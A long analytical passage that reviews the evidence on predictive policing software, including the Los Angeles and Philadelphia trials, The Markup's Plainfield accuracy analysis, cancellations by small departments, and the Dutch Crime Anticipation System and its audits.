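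The trial is best known for a 7.4 percent reduction in crime. That figure comes from a regression, which estimated how a division's daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in its boxes. When officers used the algorithm's map, 1,000 additional minutes were associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that works out to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the 58.2 expected with no patrols in the boxes. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

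Although the maps were assigned at random, the time officers spent in the boxes depended on when they were free, and on days with many burglaries they had more calls to answer. Crime could therefore reduce patrol time, so days with more patrolling could have less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

A safer test compares crime on algorithm days with crime on analyst days, which the paper's accuracy tables allow roughly. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. These differences are tiny, but random variation could hide an advantage of several percent for either map. The Southwest counts leave out some shifts, so they are harder to compare.

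The estimated 7.4 percent reduction in target crimes also needs explaining. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained only 4.7 percent of these crimes on days when officers had the other map, and 3.9 percent when they had the algorithm's. Preventing every crime in the boxes would have cut the division's total by less than 5 percent, so a reduction that large there would require the patrols to prevent crime on other streets too. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer in a box may avoid committing crimes for hours, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

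The paper's authors had an interest in the result. Two of the seven, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, three others sat on its board of advisors, and the remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the company ties and credits grants from the National Science Foundation and US military research offices. Random assignment and blinding limit how an interested author can bias a trial, but not which estimate goes in the abstract. The abstract reports the 7.4 percent figure and no significant effect from the analysts' maps, which encourages readers to conclude that the algorithm prevented more crime.

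Three years later, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), co-written by two of the trial's researchers, conceded that the estimates were too imprecise to show a larger drop with the algorithm than with the analysts. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's register of program ratings, still lists the trial as "Promising" and calls the difference from the analysts statistically significant. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a policing research center's guide to evaluations, classes the study as "Very Rigorous" and "Effective." A commissioner who checked either source before renewing a contract would have come away more confident in the result than those two researchers were.

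### Arrests inside the boxes

In the 2018 paper, Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm's map changed who was arrested. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly on algorithm days, and in Southwest they were slightly lower.

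Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests when the algorithm had drawn them: 326, compared with 169 in the analysts' boxes, after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. The authors attribute this to the higher number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower there, which answers the charge that officers became quicker to arrest. The share of those arrested who were Black or Latino was also similar, at about 90 percent in the algorithm's boxes and 88 percent in the analysts', but people on the streets the algorithm marked were still subject to about twice as many arrests.

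The small number of arrests also limits the finding on racial shares. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70 percent of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's. Chance could produce that difference, but a real difference of that size could also go undetected.

Arrests also make up only 1.6 percent of the Los Angeles department's roughly 1.5 million public contacts a year, by the paper's figures. The study had no data on stops, searches or brief detentions. Brantingham and colleagues think it improbable that these rose while arrests did not. Their argument is reasonable for a whole division, but it does little to rule out an increase inside the boxes, where arrests did rise.

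Both maps sent officers to marked boxes, so the study cannot show how either compares with ordinary patrol, the comparison that mattered most to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. It also cannot detect a feedback loop that develops over years, because the two maps alternated in the same divisions and drew on the same crime records. Brantingham and Mohler were still directors of PredPol when the paper appeared.

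### Philadelphia: one forecast, three kinds of patrol

In Philadelphia the researchers wanted to know what police should do with a forecast once they have one. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly assigned twenty police districts to four groups of five:

- In awareness districts, officers heard at roll call which places the software had marked and paid attention to them when they could.
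- Marked-car districts added a police car dedicated to those places.
- Unmarked-car districts used a plain car instead, often with officers out of uniform.
- Control districts had no access to the software and policed as usual.

The Philadelphia trial targeted property crime during the day for three months in 2015. After a new random draw, it targeted violent crime in the evening and at night for another three months. CrimeSolutions reports that NIJ funded the work and that Temple University carried it out with the police. One of the authors, Kevin Bethel, was the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrol at the time. His involvement helped get districts to cooperate, but it also means that the police helped evaluate themselves.

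The software, HunchLab, marked three boxes per district each day, each 500 feet on a side. Two design choices made it slightly less accurate. It had to mark three boxes even in quiet districts, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

The cars had no automatic location system, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted every fifteen minutes what the officers were doing. They saw that officers could not stay inside a map cell little bigger than a city block, partly because many streets were one-way, so they also counted crimes in the neighboring cells.

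With marked cars, property crime in this wider area was 31 percent lower than expected. It was 40 percent lower in the eight hours after the patrol ended, which suggests that offenders had not simply waited for the car to leave. The roll-call briefings and unmarked cars made no meaningful difference. These results support visible patrols more than simply showing officers a forecast and hoping they find time to act on it. Los Angeles officers were using PredPol in much that way when the inspector general found that most of their visits lasted less than a minute.

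The five control districts together recorded only 68 property crimes in the forecast areas over the three months. If the marked-car districts would otherwise have had about the same number, a 31 percent cut prevented about 21 crimes. Five cars working eight hours a day for ninety days put in 3,600 hours, or about 170 hours per crime prevented, not counting the benefit in the eight hours after each shift. Ratcliffe and colleagues say the reductions were probably too small to affect property crime across a district or the city, and that the trial had too little statistical power because the areas were small.

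CrimeSolutions nevertheless rates the program "Ineffective." It treats the three patrol types as three studies and weighs their results for property and violent crime together. Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant fall. Two showed significant increases in violent crime, of 56 percent in the awareness districts and 24 percent in the marked-car districts. The control districts' forecast areas had 24 violent crimes, so those percentages would amount to roughly thirteen and six extra crimes. A roll-call briefing seems unlikely to cause thirteen assaults or robberies, and I would not give either figure much weight.

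The register also gives the fall in property crime under marked-car patrols as 46 percent rather than 31. Both figures may describe the same gap. If a control area has 100 crimes and a patrolled area has 69, the patrolled area has 31 percent fewer than the control area, and the control area has about 45 percent more than the patrolled area.

Both readings are defensible because they answer different questions. A city deciding whether to adopt the whole package has reason to heed the rating. A commander who already has a forecast and a spare car learns more from the paper, which suggests keeping the car clearly visible. Neither the rating nor the paper shows that the forecast was needed, because no district sent a dedicated marked car to places an analyst had picked.

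### What the evidence on hot spots can support

The research on hot spots policing is much larger and more favorable. CrimeSolutions rates the practice "Effective" for reducing overall crime and "Promising" for violent crime and for property crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, in which studies reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder for 80 percent of the interventions. According to RAND, studies tend to find that crime also falls on nearby streets, rather than moving there from the patrolled places.

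Forecasting software often benefits from the reputation of hot spots policing. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think tank overview from July 2026, describes disciplined, transparent forecasting as a natural extension of hot spots policing. That is a fair description of the tactic, but it falls short as evidence for the software. Hot spot trials usually give extra patrols to some high-crime places and not to others, so they test the patrols while holding the method of choosing places constant.

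| Trial | How police chose the places | How the patrols differed | What it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hot spot trial | Past crime, in both groups | Extra patrol or usual patrol | Whether extra patrol reduces crime |
| Shreveport | Forecast or map of recent crimes | Tactics and hours varied by command | The two programs as delivered |
| Los Angeles | Algorithm or analyst | Same officers and instructions | Whether the algorithm's places led to less crime |
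| Philadelphia | Forecast, in all three patrol groups | Briefing, marked car or unmarked car | Which use of a forecast reduces crime |

Hot spot patrols need little software. In a well-known earlier experiment in Philadelphia, which Mohler and colleagues describe, researchers ranked places by three years of recorded crime, giving the latest year full weight, the year before half and the year before that a quarter. Anyone could reproduce the ranking in a spreadsheet, and the main expense was the officers. They patrolled sixty of the places on foot for sixteen hours a day, five days a week, and crime there was 23 percent lower than in sixty similar places.

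Better forecasts could still matter when officers are scarce. A force that can spare only half an hour per place gains by choosing places where more crime would otherwise occur, and the Los Angeles algorithm chose such places more often than the analysts did. But the force benefits from the algorithm only if officers go to those places, stay long enough and do something that deters crime, and if the algorithm beats the best simple method available to the analyst. None of the three trials showed that all these conditions were met.

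Reports from police departments are more favorable. According to the R Street Institute, crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in two Atlanta zones that piloted PredPol in 2013 and rose in the zones without it, and the department then expanded the software citywide. The institute notes that more rigorous tests have produced more modest findings. This is broadly right, although the findings are modest partly because some trials were too small to detect small benefits.

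NIJ's summary of the Shreveport evaluation recommends that future trials use the same tactics and effort in both groups and check what officers actually do. It also suggests comparing forecast maps with ordinary hot spot maps to see whether they would send officers to different places. A department can make that comparison before changing any patrols. If the two maps mostly overlap, forecasting software has little room to improve on the analyst's hot spot map.

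## Plainfield and other American departments that stopped using the software

Many smaller police departments also bought PredPol and later stopped using it, usually without an inspector general or anyone else examining their patrols. The most detailed measurements come from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. In January 2021, reporters followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unprotected server and downloaded nearly three years of forecasts for dozens of departments. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published in October 2023, compares the Plainfield forecasts from that download with the crimes the city's police recorded.

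### Plainfield: 80 forecasts a day

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 297 days in 2018, from late February to mid-December. The software made 80 forecasts a day, or 23,760 in all, at about 360 locations. Each forecast gave a type of crime, a box of roughly 500 by 500 feet and a police shift of a little over eleven hours. The reporters counted a forecast as correct if police recorded a crime of that type in that box during that shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses, which increased the area of each box by 44 percent and made a match more likely. They also left out 129 forecasts because police had visited the box during the forecast period.

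Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts matched a crime, a hit rate of less than half a percent.

| Type of crime | Forecasts analyzed | Crimes recorded | Crimes that matched a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 |
| All forecast types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 |

The hit rate is low partly because the software made so many forecasts. If each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one forecast, the hit rate would still have been only 1.4 percent. The last column is more informative, and it shows that the forecasts missed nine crimes in ten.

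The Markup concludes that the software did slightly better than choosing locations at random. A rough calculation supports this for burglary but not for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so one enlarged box takes in about 1/465 of the city. Police recorded about 0.22 robberies and aggravated assaults per shift, so a randomly placed box would match one about 0.05 percent of the time. The software's predictions matched one 0.6 percent of the time, roughly twelve times the random rate. For burglary, the software's match rate was about twice the random rate.

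Predicting robberies better than random guesses is easy, though, because robberies cluster, and a list of last year's robbery addresses would do it too. The Markup did not test the software against such a list, so its figures can't show whether the forecasts improved on what Plainfield's police already knew.

### Could patrols have prevented the predicted crimes?

The company argued that patrols in the boxes deter crime, which would lower the hit rate. But patrols can only deter crime in the boxes if officers go there, and Plainfield officers had recorded visits for only 129 forecasts, or one in 184. Even if every visit had prevented a matching crime, counting those forecasts as correct would leave the hit rate below 1 percent.

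Police recorded no matching crime in the 44 robbery and assault boxes that officers visited. At the software's usual hit rate, only about 0.25 matching crimes would be expected in 44 boxes, so the absence of recorded crime isn't evidence that the visits deterred any.

The records of visits may be incomplete. The Markup wrote in its methodology that dispatchers logged visits when officers radioed in their locations, but in its main article it described an automated system that tagged police vehicles. If dispatchers kept the log, officers who drove through an area the software had marked without radioing in would have left no record. But Plainfield officials said that they never used the forecasts to direct patrols and that the recorded visits were coincidences. If so, any unrecorded visits were also ordinary police traffic, which passes through unmarked streets too.

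Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," and said that was why the department got rid of the software. The contract listed a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a one-year extension. Guarino thought the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring program for children.

The visit records support Guarino's account, although a department has an obvious reason to play down its use of software that reporters have linked to racial bias. The company's website, however, quoted a Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who said that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and that a robbery had taken place ten feet from a forecast. Guarino did not recognize the incident. Brown, who retired in 2018, may have trained officers who then ignored the boxes.

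The Markup asked all 38 departments in its original investigation for records of visits, but only Plainfield supplied enough to analyze. Elsewhere, outsiders could not test the deterrence argument, and the company could not use it to prove success. *Predictive policing AI is a bigger scam than psychic detectives* (The Next Web, 2019) quotes a Los Angeles Times interview in which PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said it was "virtually impossible" to attribute a rise or fall in crime to one thing. He was right to be cautious, but PredPol had advertised its customers' drops in crime.

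Courts were unlikely to provide the missing oversight. None of the other 37 departments could identify an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast, and representatives of the national associations of defense lawyers and district attorneys could not recall a trial that began with a forecast.

### Why small departments canceled

Police in Mountain View, California, used PredPol from late 2013 to June 2018, paying $12,500 for the first year and $14,000 for each later one. Their spokeswoman's only assessment was that "the results were mixed," according to Levitsky's February 2019 local newspaper report, *Mountain View, Palo Alto police dabbled with crime prediction software*. She also said the department had hired its own crime analyst five months before it dropped the software.

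The police department in Milpitas, California, left a three-year, $37,000 contract for the software after about a year, according to Government Technology's *Milpitas, Calif., Police Department Nixes Predictive Policing Contract* (2016). Its chief, Steve Pangelinan, said the department often had too few officers to patrol the boxes on the software's maps and still answer urgent calls, and that its own methods of tracking crime were often more accurate. In Rio Rancho, New Mexico, Captain Andrew Rodriguez said of the software, "It wasn't telling us anything we didn't know."

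These are different complaints. Rodriguez did not say that the forecasts were wrong. An accurate forecast can still be useless if it marks a street that every officer already watches. Pangelinan questioned the forecasts' accuracy but gave no figures, and the algorithm had outperformed the analysts in the Los Angeles and Kent trials. His staffing problem would have arisen with any map that required extra patrols. Mountain View's answer is too vague to assess.

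Officers' distrust of the software also mattered. Captain Brian Bubar of San Pablo, a California town of 2.4 square miles, was a patrol officer when his chief introduced it at a briefing in 2013. He recalled in *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) that he could never explain how the software chose its boxes, and that patrol officers found it almost offensive that the city was paying for it to identify places they already had. San Pablo's subscription ended in 2015.

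None of these officials mentioned a goal that the software had failed to meet. Before Milpitas started using it, Pangelinan had said that it would "hopefully reduce crime." Recorded serious crime there rose by 4 percent in 2014 and fell by more than 8 percent in 2015, when the department had probably already stopped using PredPol. If the department had kept the software, people might have credited it with the fall.

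Published evaluations were also rare. Lipton reports that the records organization MuckRock sent requests to more than 50 agencies known to have used PredPol, and none of those that replied could provide a validation study. Mountain View did send files when Harris separately requested evidence of effectiveness (*Effectiveness of PredPol predictive policing systems (Mountain View Police Department)*, 2018). But Harris had also asked for studies by other organizations, so the reply does not show that the department had done its own.

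Police in Hagerstown, Maryland, commissioned a study of their $15,000-a-year forecasting service and canceled it in 2018 after receiving the results, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the forecasts. This could happen if the records gave the station as the location when a victim came in to report a theft from elsewhere, an error an analyst could check for in an afternoon.

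Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using the software. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, criticized the software in a 2019 master's thesis, writing that officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime. Yet the company supplied an average of 231 forecasts a day to Niles, an Illinois town with about half of Plainfield's population. Elgin's deputy chief later called the software "policing bias-by-proxy" in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

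### Who knew about the software

The public could easily miss both the purchase and the cancellation. Palo Alto's city council approved $20,000 for PredPol in January 2013 as part of a $105,397 package of police equipment. The package was on the consent calendar, a list of items the council passes together without discussion, and the city's report called the product only "crime prevention software." When Levitsky asked six years later, a Palo Alto councilwoman, the mayor of Mountain View and a former Mountain View mayor said they had never heard of PredPol.

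None of the reports on Mountain View, Milpitas, Rio Rancho or Plainfield mentions an announcement to residents that the program had ended. The police explained their decisions when journalists contacted them, sometimes years later. Palo Alto's trial ended in 2015, but The Next Web wrote in July 2019 that the program was "finally being shuttered."

The low price helps explain this, since a council has little reason to debate a $14,000 subscription. Pangelinan said the software had not really cost Milpitas anything because a state grant covered the $12,500 it spent. In KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* (2020), Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, complained that cities never demand a cost-benefit analysis before buying such technology.

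A police chief can cancel a product that officers find useless without a public hearing, but if he does so quietly, other cities can't learn from the experience. Palo Alto stopped using PredPol in 2015, while neighboring Mountain View kept paying for it until 2018. Plainfield was using a paid subscription in 2018, well after Milpitas had concluded that the software wasn't worth the cost.

### Chicago: the inspector general reports after the end

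The Chicago Police Department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop risk scores for individuals, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The grant period ended on September 30, 2019, and the department shut the program down on November 1. The inspector general's office published its advisory the following January.

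The office had been gathering evidence since at least April 2019, so its inquiry may have influenced the decision. But the department would have struggled to continue anyway. In January 2019 it still had no plan for running the program after the grant ended. In August, when it told the office it intended to stop, it had not yet obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, whose researchers calculated the scores.

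Evaluation had also lagged behind the software. RAND assessed the first version, but when its report came out, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two through five. Departments that use risk maps can face the same problem, because a vendor can dismiss an unfavorable study by saying that it concerns an old version.

The advisory came too late to affect whether the program continued, but shutting it down properly still required work because the scores had spread into arrest reports, briefings for the mayor's office, and records available to the sheriff and prosecutors. The inspector general's office recommended that police delete the scores from their databases, remove references to them from standing orders, inform commanders, and confirm that outside agencies no longer had access. A risk map leaves less data behind because its boxes expire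 at the end of the shift. But the arrests and stops that officers made in the boxes remain in police records, and another system can use them.

### Ending a contract without ending the practice

A department can end its contract with a vendor and still send officers to places that software has marked. Los Angeles dropped PredPol but went on mapping crime with its own software. Plainfield police, by contrast, had hardly used their software to direct patrols even while under contract. A department can also keep its contract but give up the forecasts. In 2022 the company behind PredPol offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and they chose the cheapest, which did not include automated patrol guidance.

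PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and was selling itself more broadly as a way to manage patrols. MacDonald had told KQED in 2020 that prediction was "only a small part of what we do." In September 2023, Wired reported that the company would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to its own patrol product, ResourceRouter. The Markup found no notice of the closure on Geolitica's website or social media accounts.

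SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. It had little need for the code because it had bought HunchLab, the forecasting software from the Philadelphia trial, in 2018. A Geolitica customer could therefore switch to SoundThinking and still receive forecasts without its police chief or city council deciding again whether to use them.

SoundThinking's current product page, *ResourceRouter*, describes daily location forecasts for serious crimes, with a separate risk model for each type. The software combines crime records with information such as the weather, upcoming events and the locations of liquor outlets, and it assigns patrols by shift and beat. This is place-based forecasting as the term is ordinarily used, although SoundThinking markets ResourceRouter as an alternative to predictive policing. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Rocky Mount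 Police Department* entry lists that North Carolina department's use of the software under predictive policing.

The product differs from the early version of PredPol in useful ways. It limits how long officers patrol a place and how often it sends them back, and it records what they do there. SoundThinking says the product leaves out misdemeanors and nuisance offenses to avoid a feedback loop, although the company's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* makes exceptions for simple assault and vandalism. The company relies mainly on crimes that residents report, which should weaken the loop but not the distortion seen in the Bogotá simulation.

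SoundThinking (2025) announced in April that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled during 2024. The company credited new features, but Geolitica had closed in 2023, so customers transferred from it may account for some of the growth. The announcement quotes police in the Indiana cities of South Bend and East Chicago. The East Chicago chief said the software had helped fill the gap after his department lost 45 percent of its staff. In Worcester, Massachusetts, officers have to leave their cars and patrol on foot along 20 routes suggested by ResourceRouter, according to a police report quoted in *What is ResourceRouter?*, an article in the local newsletter Worcester Sucks.

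Supervisors can follow in real time whether officers complete these patrols. SoundThinking says it uses third parties for objective assessments, but its product page does not name them or give their findings. The Philadelphia trial tested the 2015 version of HunchLab, so its results are of little use in judging the current product. South Bend's operations chief credits ResourceRouter with helping to reduce violent crime, but the announcement gives no figures or comparison area to support the claim. Sergeant Brown's praise for PredPol sounded just as confident, but Plainfield's patrol records were evidence against it.

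## The Netherlands: a national system used for ten years and ended in 2025

The Dutch police built their own forecasting software, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), so they could not blame a vendor for it and had no trade secret to protect. Dick Willems, an analyst with the Amsterdam police, designed it. Amsterdam began trying CAS in 2013, and local teams around the country later used it until the end of 2025. In that time an audit office, a government inspectorate and several groups of researchers examined CAS, and members of parliament questioned two ministers about it. None of them established how much crime the patrols had prevented.

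### From police records to a map

The clearest public description of the system is the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the online register where Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms. CAS divided the area of each local police team into squares of 125 by 125 meters, so a team covering 20 square kilometers would have had 1,280 squares. For each square and type of crime, the software counted, over a twelve-week period, the incidents in or around the square and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby.

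A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, turned these counts into a probability. In its simplest form it would be

chance of a crime = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × incidents + c × suspects))

The software picks the weights a, b and c that best fit past records. The register does not list their values. With invented values of a = −5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, a square with two recent burglaries and no burglary suspects living nearby has a 2.2 percent chance of another burglary. If three suspects live nearby, the chance rises to 5.2 percent, even with no more burglaries in the square.

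CAS then showed the squares and times of higher risk on a map. A team could request maps for up to four types of crime.

An earlier version, tested in four pilots outside Amsterdam, used many more inputs. *Predictive policing* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), the Dutch police academy's evaluation of those pilots, lists 83 variables: 28 on burglary, 28 on street robbery, 19 on the population from the national statistics office, and 8 technical ones. That was only about a third of the number used in the Amsterdam version. In the pilots, past crime largely determined the forecasts and the other variables hardly mattered.

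The pilot maps covered eight-hour blocks and marked the 3 percent of squares with the highest risk of burglary, or about 38 of the 1,280 in the example. In Amsterdam, the top 3 percent had contained 13.5 percent of burglaries, 4.5 times the share expected by chance. When the police included near hits, meaning burglaries in a square next to a marked one, the share was 30.6 percent; in an earlier Amsterdam analysis it was about 40 percent.

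Counting near hits makes the map look better than it is. Each square has eight neighbors, so if the marked squares were all far apart, they and their neighbors would cover 27 percent of the area, and having 30.6 percent of burglaries fall there would be barely better than chance. High-risk squares probably lay close together, which would make the real result better than that. Mali and colleagues could not say how much better, because they did not know how many neighboring squares there were. They also could not tell whether the Amsterdam figures held for the four pilot teams.

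### The information hub

The map went to each team's information hub, not straight to patrol officers. Staff there did the job of the crime analyst, combining the map with other police information to advise on where to deploy people. *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, an article for police professionals published by Website voor de politie, describes the forecasts as information for directing police work, not as a way to set patrol routes directly.

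This human step mattered because the software could find a pattern without finding its cause. The Rathenau Instituut's *Dutch Police* points out that CAS did not show whether a housing corporation could achieve more than extra patrols. For example, if burglars keep returning to a block because its back doors have poor locks, the owner can do more by fitting better locks than the police can by patrolling.

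In the pilots, hub staff were supposed to find out why a square had a high risk, but Mali and colleagues found that they mostly collected details of earlier burglaries, such as addresses, times, methods and stolen goods. The staff were trying to confirm the forecasts because they did not trust them, though they also said the forecasts rarely surprised them. The evaluators found this distrust odd, since someone who plans next week's patrols from last month's burglaries is also making a forecast without stating it.

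The staff had practical reasons for not going further. The project had given them no set method, their analytical tools were modest, and they needed permission for some work. Their colleagues did not usually expect more than the routine from them, and did not always appreciate it when they did more.

Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva followed hub staff, whom they call intelligence officers, during a 31-month study of one Dutch police department. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, their paper in *Organization Science*, describes how the job changed. At first the intelligence officers were messengers, who listed the algorithm's predictions and passed them to police managers. This did not work, so they became interpreters and tried to learn more about both the algorithm and police work. They came to understand what the police needed but could not find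 out how the algorithm had reached its predictions. In the end they became curators and substituted their own judgment for the predictions.

Their influence grew at each stage. In *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, another paper on predictive policing in the Dutch police, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman also found that staff meant only to support officers increasingly steered what the police did. Managers could not check the algorithm either, so they depended on the people who seemed to understand it.

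The study covers one department, so it does not show how common this was elsewhere in the country. Where it happened, it undermined any review of the software, because an auditor could test the model for bias and find none while patrols followed advice that a hub employee had written from experience.

Waardenburg and her coauthors attribute the problem to the opacity of learning algorithms. This may fit the earlier versions, which had dozens or hundreds of variables, but it fits the model in the register less well, because anyone who has the weights of a logistic regression with a few counts can work out why a square scored high. The police also released CAS's variables and an outline of its code in April 2021, after a freedom of information request. A hub employee needed something simpler than the code, such as a note beside each marked square listing the reasons for its score, for example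 four recent burglaries and two suspects living nearby. Mali and colleagues had similarly suggested that the police consider showing expected numbers of crimes instead of probabilities and adding leads that a team could act on.

The study *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* found that data professionals in the Dutch police used their own discretion and were aware of public values. But they also used various arguments to distance themselves from responsibility or play it down. This makes it hard to hold anyone to account, because the commander can blame the advice, and the person who wrote it can blame the software or the commander.

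### The four pilots

The national pilot ran from mid-October 2015 to February 1, 2016, in local teams in Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoorn and Hoefkade (The Hague). The organizers chose teams that were willing to put in the time and had reasonably well-organized crime data. The plan's hypothesis was that burglary would fall more, or rise less, in these teams' areas than in the areas of teams without forecasts.

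The evaluation was not fully independent. Reinder Doeleman, who commissioned it, headed the Amsterdam police department where Willems worked and saw the pilot partly as a way to introduce the method elsewhere. The evaluators worked for the police academy, but they still reported results that must have disappointed Doeleman.

Each commander used the map differently, as in Shreveport. The table gives the average monthly change in burglaries from September 2015 to February 2016, compared with the same months a year earlier.

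| Team | How police used the forecasts | Change in burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Enschede | Reminders at briefings and small maps, but no officers assigned | −8.9% |
| Groningen-Noord | Whole shifts dedicated to the forecasts | −7.8% |
| Hoorn | Neighborhood officers wrote orders, which often went no further | −5.2% |
| Hoefkade | A booklet of places and times for at most two officers, often none | +8.6% |
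| Netherlands | | −13.9% |

Burglary fell less than it did nationally in three of the four teams, and it rose in the fourth, Hoefkade. Total crime fell faster in Enschede and Groningen-Noord than it did nationally, but Mali and colleagues doubted that the forecasts were the reason. They found no indication of any of the expected effects.

This is weak evidence that forecasts do not help. The pilot covered only about three and a half of the six months compared, which would dilute any effect, and monthly burglary counts in a single team's area can vary a lot by chance. The plan was to compare each team's area with another area in the same year, but the evaluators used the team's own previous year because areas differ in population and buildings. They then compared the result with the national trend, which includes many places that do not resemble Enschede or Hoefkade.

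The patrols also changed too little for a fair test. Groningen-Noord, which made the greatest effort, hoped to cut burglaries by 40 percent. Because the risk was highest in the evening, its managers tried to move as many officers as possible to the late shift. The regional leadership allowed them to depart from the working hours law if necessary. But the planning staff refused to help break the law, officers cited their own scheduling rules, and the roster never permanently changed. In the other teams, a marked square was mostly a suggestion that officers could ignore.

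In a survey, nearly 80 percent of officers called predictive policing relevant to their work, but only 13 percent said they would really miss the information. Most did not think it had made them more effective. About a third wanted to continue using it, a fifth definitely did not, and 44 percent had no strong opinion. Officers in Groningen-Noord were more positive about its effectiveness than those in Hoorn and Hoefkade, although burglary in Groningen-Noord had fallen by little more than half the national rate.

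Despite these findings, Mali and colleagues wrote that the question was how the police should introduce predictive policing, not whether they should. They considered it an almost unstoppable development, and other local teams had already started using CAS during the pilot. They attributed the disappointing results to the gap between what the method could do and what the teams had done with it.

This argument has some merit, because a map that nobody follows cannot prevent burglaries, but the same argument can excuse almost any result. If four willing teams with extra guidance could not turn the forecasts into different patrols, there was little reason to expect better from teams that had not volunteered. The sixteen recommendations covered better data, better advice, stronger leadership and more enthusiasm. One was to record what police did in response to forecasts, which a later evaluation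 would have needed. None set a result at which the police should stop using the system.

### Amnesty, the auditors and the minister

Outside criticism began early. In 2015, the civil rights organization Bits of Freedom gave the Dutch police its Big Brother Award for predictive policing. Amnesty International (2020) later called the Netherlands one of the countries at the forefront of the practice, but its investigation covered a different project, Sensing, in the city of Roermond. According to Amnesty, police there recorded passing cars and scored how likely the occupants were to be coming to pickpocket or shoplift, partly using indicators meant to show whether they came from Eastern Europe.

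Amnesty also objected to CAS. A justice minister later summarized its objections in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), a set of written questions and answers from the lower house of parliament. Amnesty warned that CAS could adopt and amplify existing prejudices, that nobody could tell how it reached some of its predictions, that linking so much data amounted to unlawful mass surveillance, and that its contribution to safety was unclear. The doubt about safety proved well founded, but the surveillance charge fits Sensing better than CAS, which used counts for each square rather than the movements of individual cars.

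The Netherlands Court of Audit, an oversight body with access to the police's own files, carried out the next check. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), published in May, reported that CAS failed the Court's basic requirements on several counts. Most importantly, the police did not check CAS for bias. The Court recommended regular checks, both while designing an algorithm and while using it.

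The Court had found a missing check, not discrimination. Answering questions about the audit on June 29, 2022, the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, said the Court's report noted that the police used no variables that encouraged discrimination (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, 2022). But without a test of the maps, nobody could know whether variables that looked harmless led to more patrols in neighborhoods with many residents of migrant background.

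Yeşilgöz-Zegerius saw no need to switch CAS off. She wrote that the Court's detailed assessment had rated 23 of the police's measures against risk as effective, and that in most of the other cases the police had acted but had not documented it well enough. She also cited a 2021 review by the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which had read the code and found it clear and easy to follow, and more than ten studies by students and doctoral researchers over four years.

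These reviews covered less than she suggested. The Inspectorate was preparing a framework for future supervision and gave no opinion on the Court's concerns. Clear code shows how the software calculates a score, but someone has to run it on real records and compare the results to see which neighborhoods receive the patrols. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius conceded that CAS might distinguish between groups indirectly and asked the police to check the model and its data again for bias.

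Yeşilgöz-Zegerius's main defense was that the crime history came mostly from reports by citizens, so the software would do little to amplify the police's own bias. PredPol's makers had used the same defense, and uneven reporting by victims weakens it here too. She wrote that police used CAS against burglary, vandalism and drug dealing, but the defense fits drug dealing poorly. Burglary victims usually call the police and drug buyers do not, so records of dealing depend much more on where officers look.

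The population data caused a separate dispute. VICE had listed some of the variables once used in CAS, including "Number of social benefits recipients" and "Number of non-Western immigrants." In June 2022, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius said that the published variables did not include origin or nationality. According to the answers in the Tweede Kamer document of 2026, CAS still used neighborhood statistics on income, age, household type and socioeconomic status through 2022, and the police then stopped using them.

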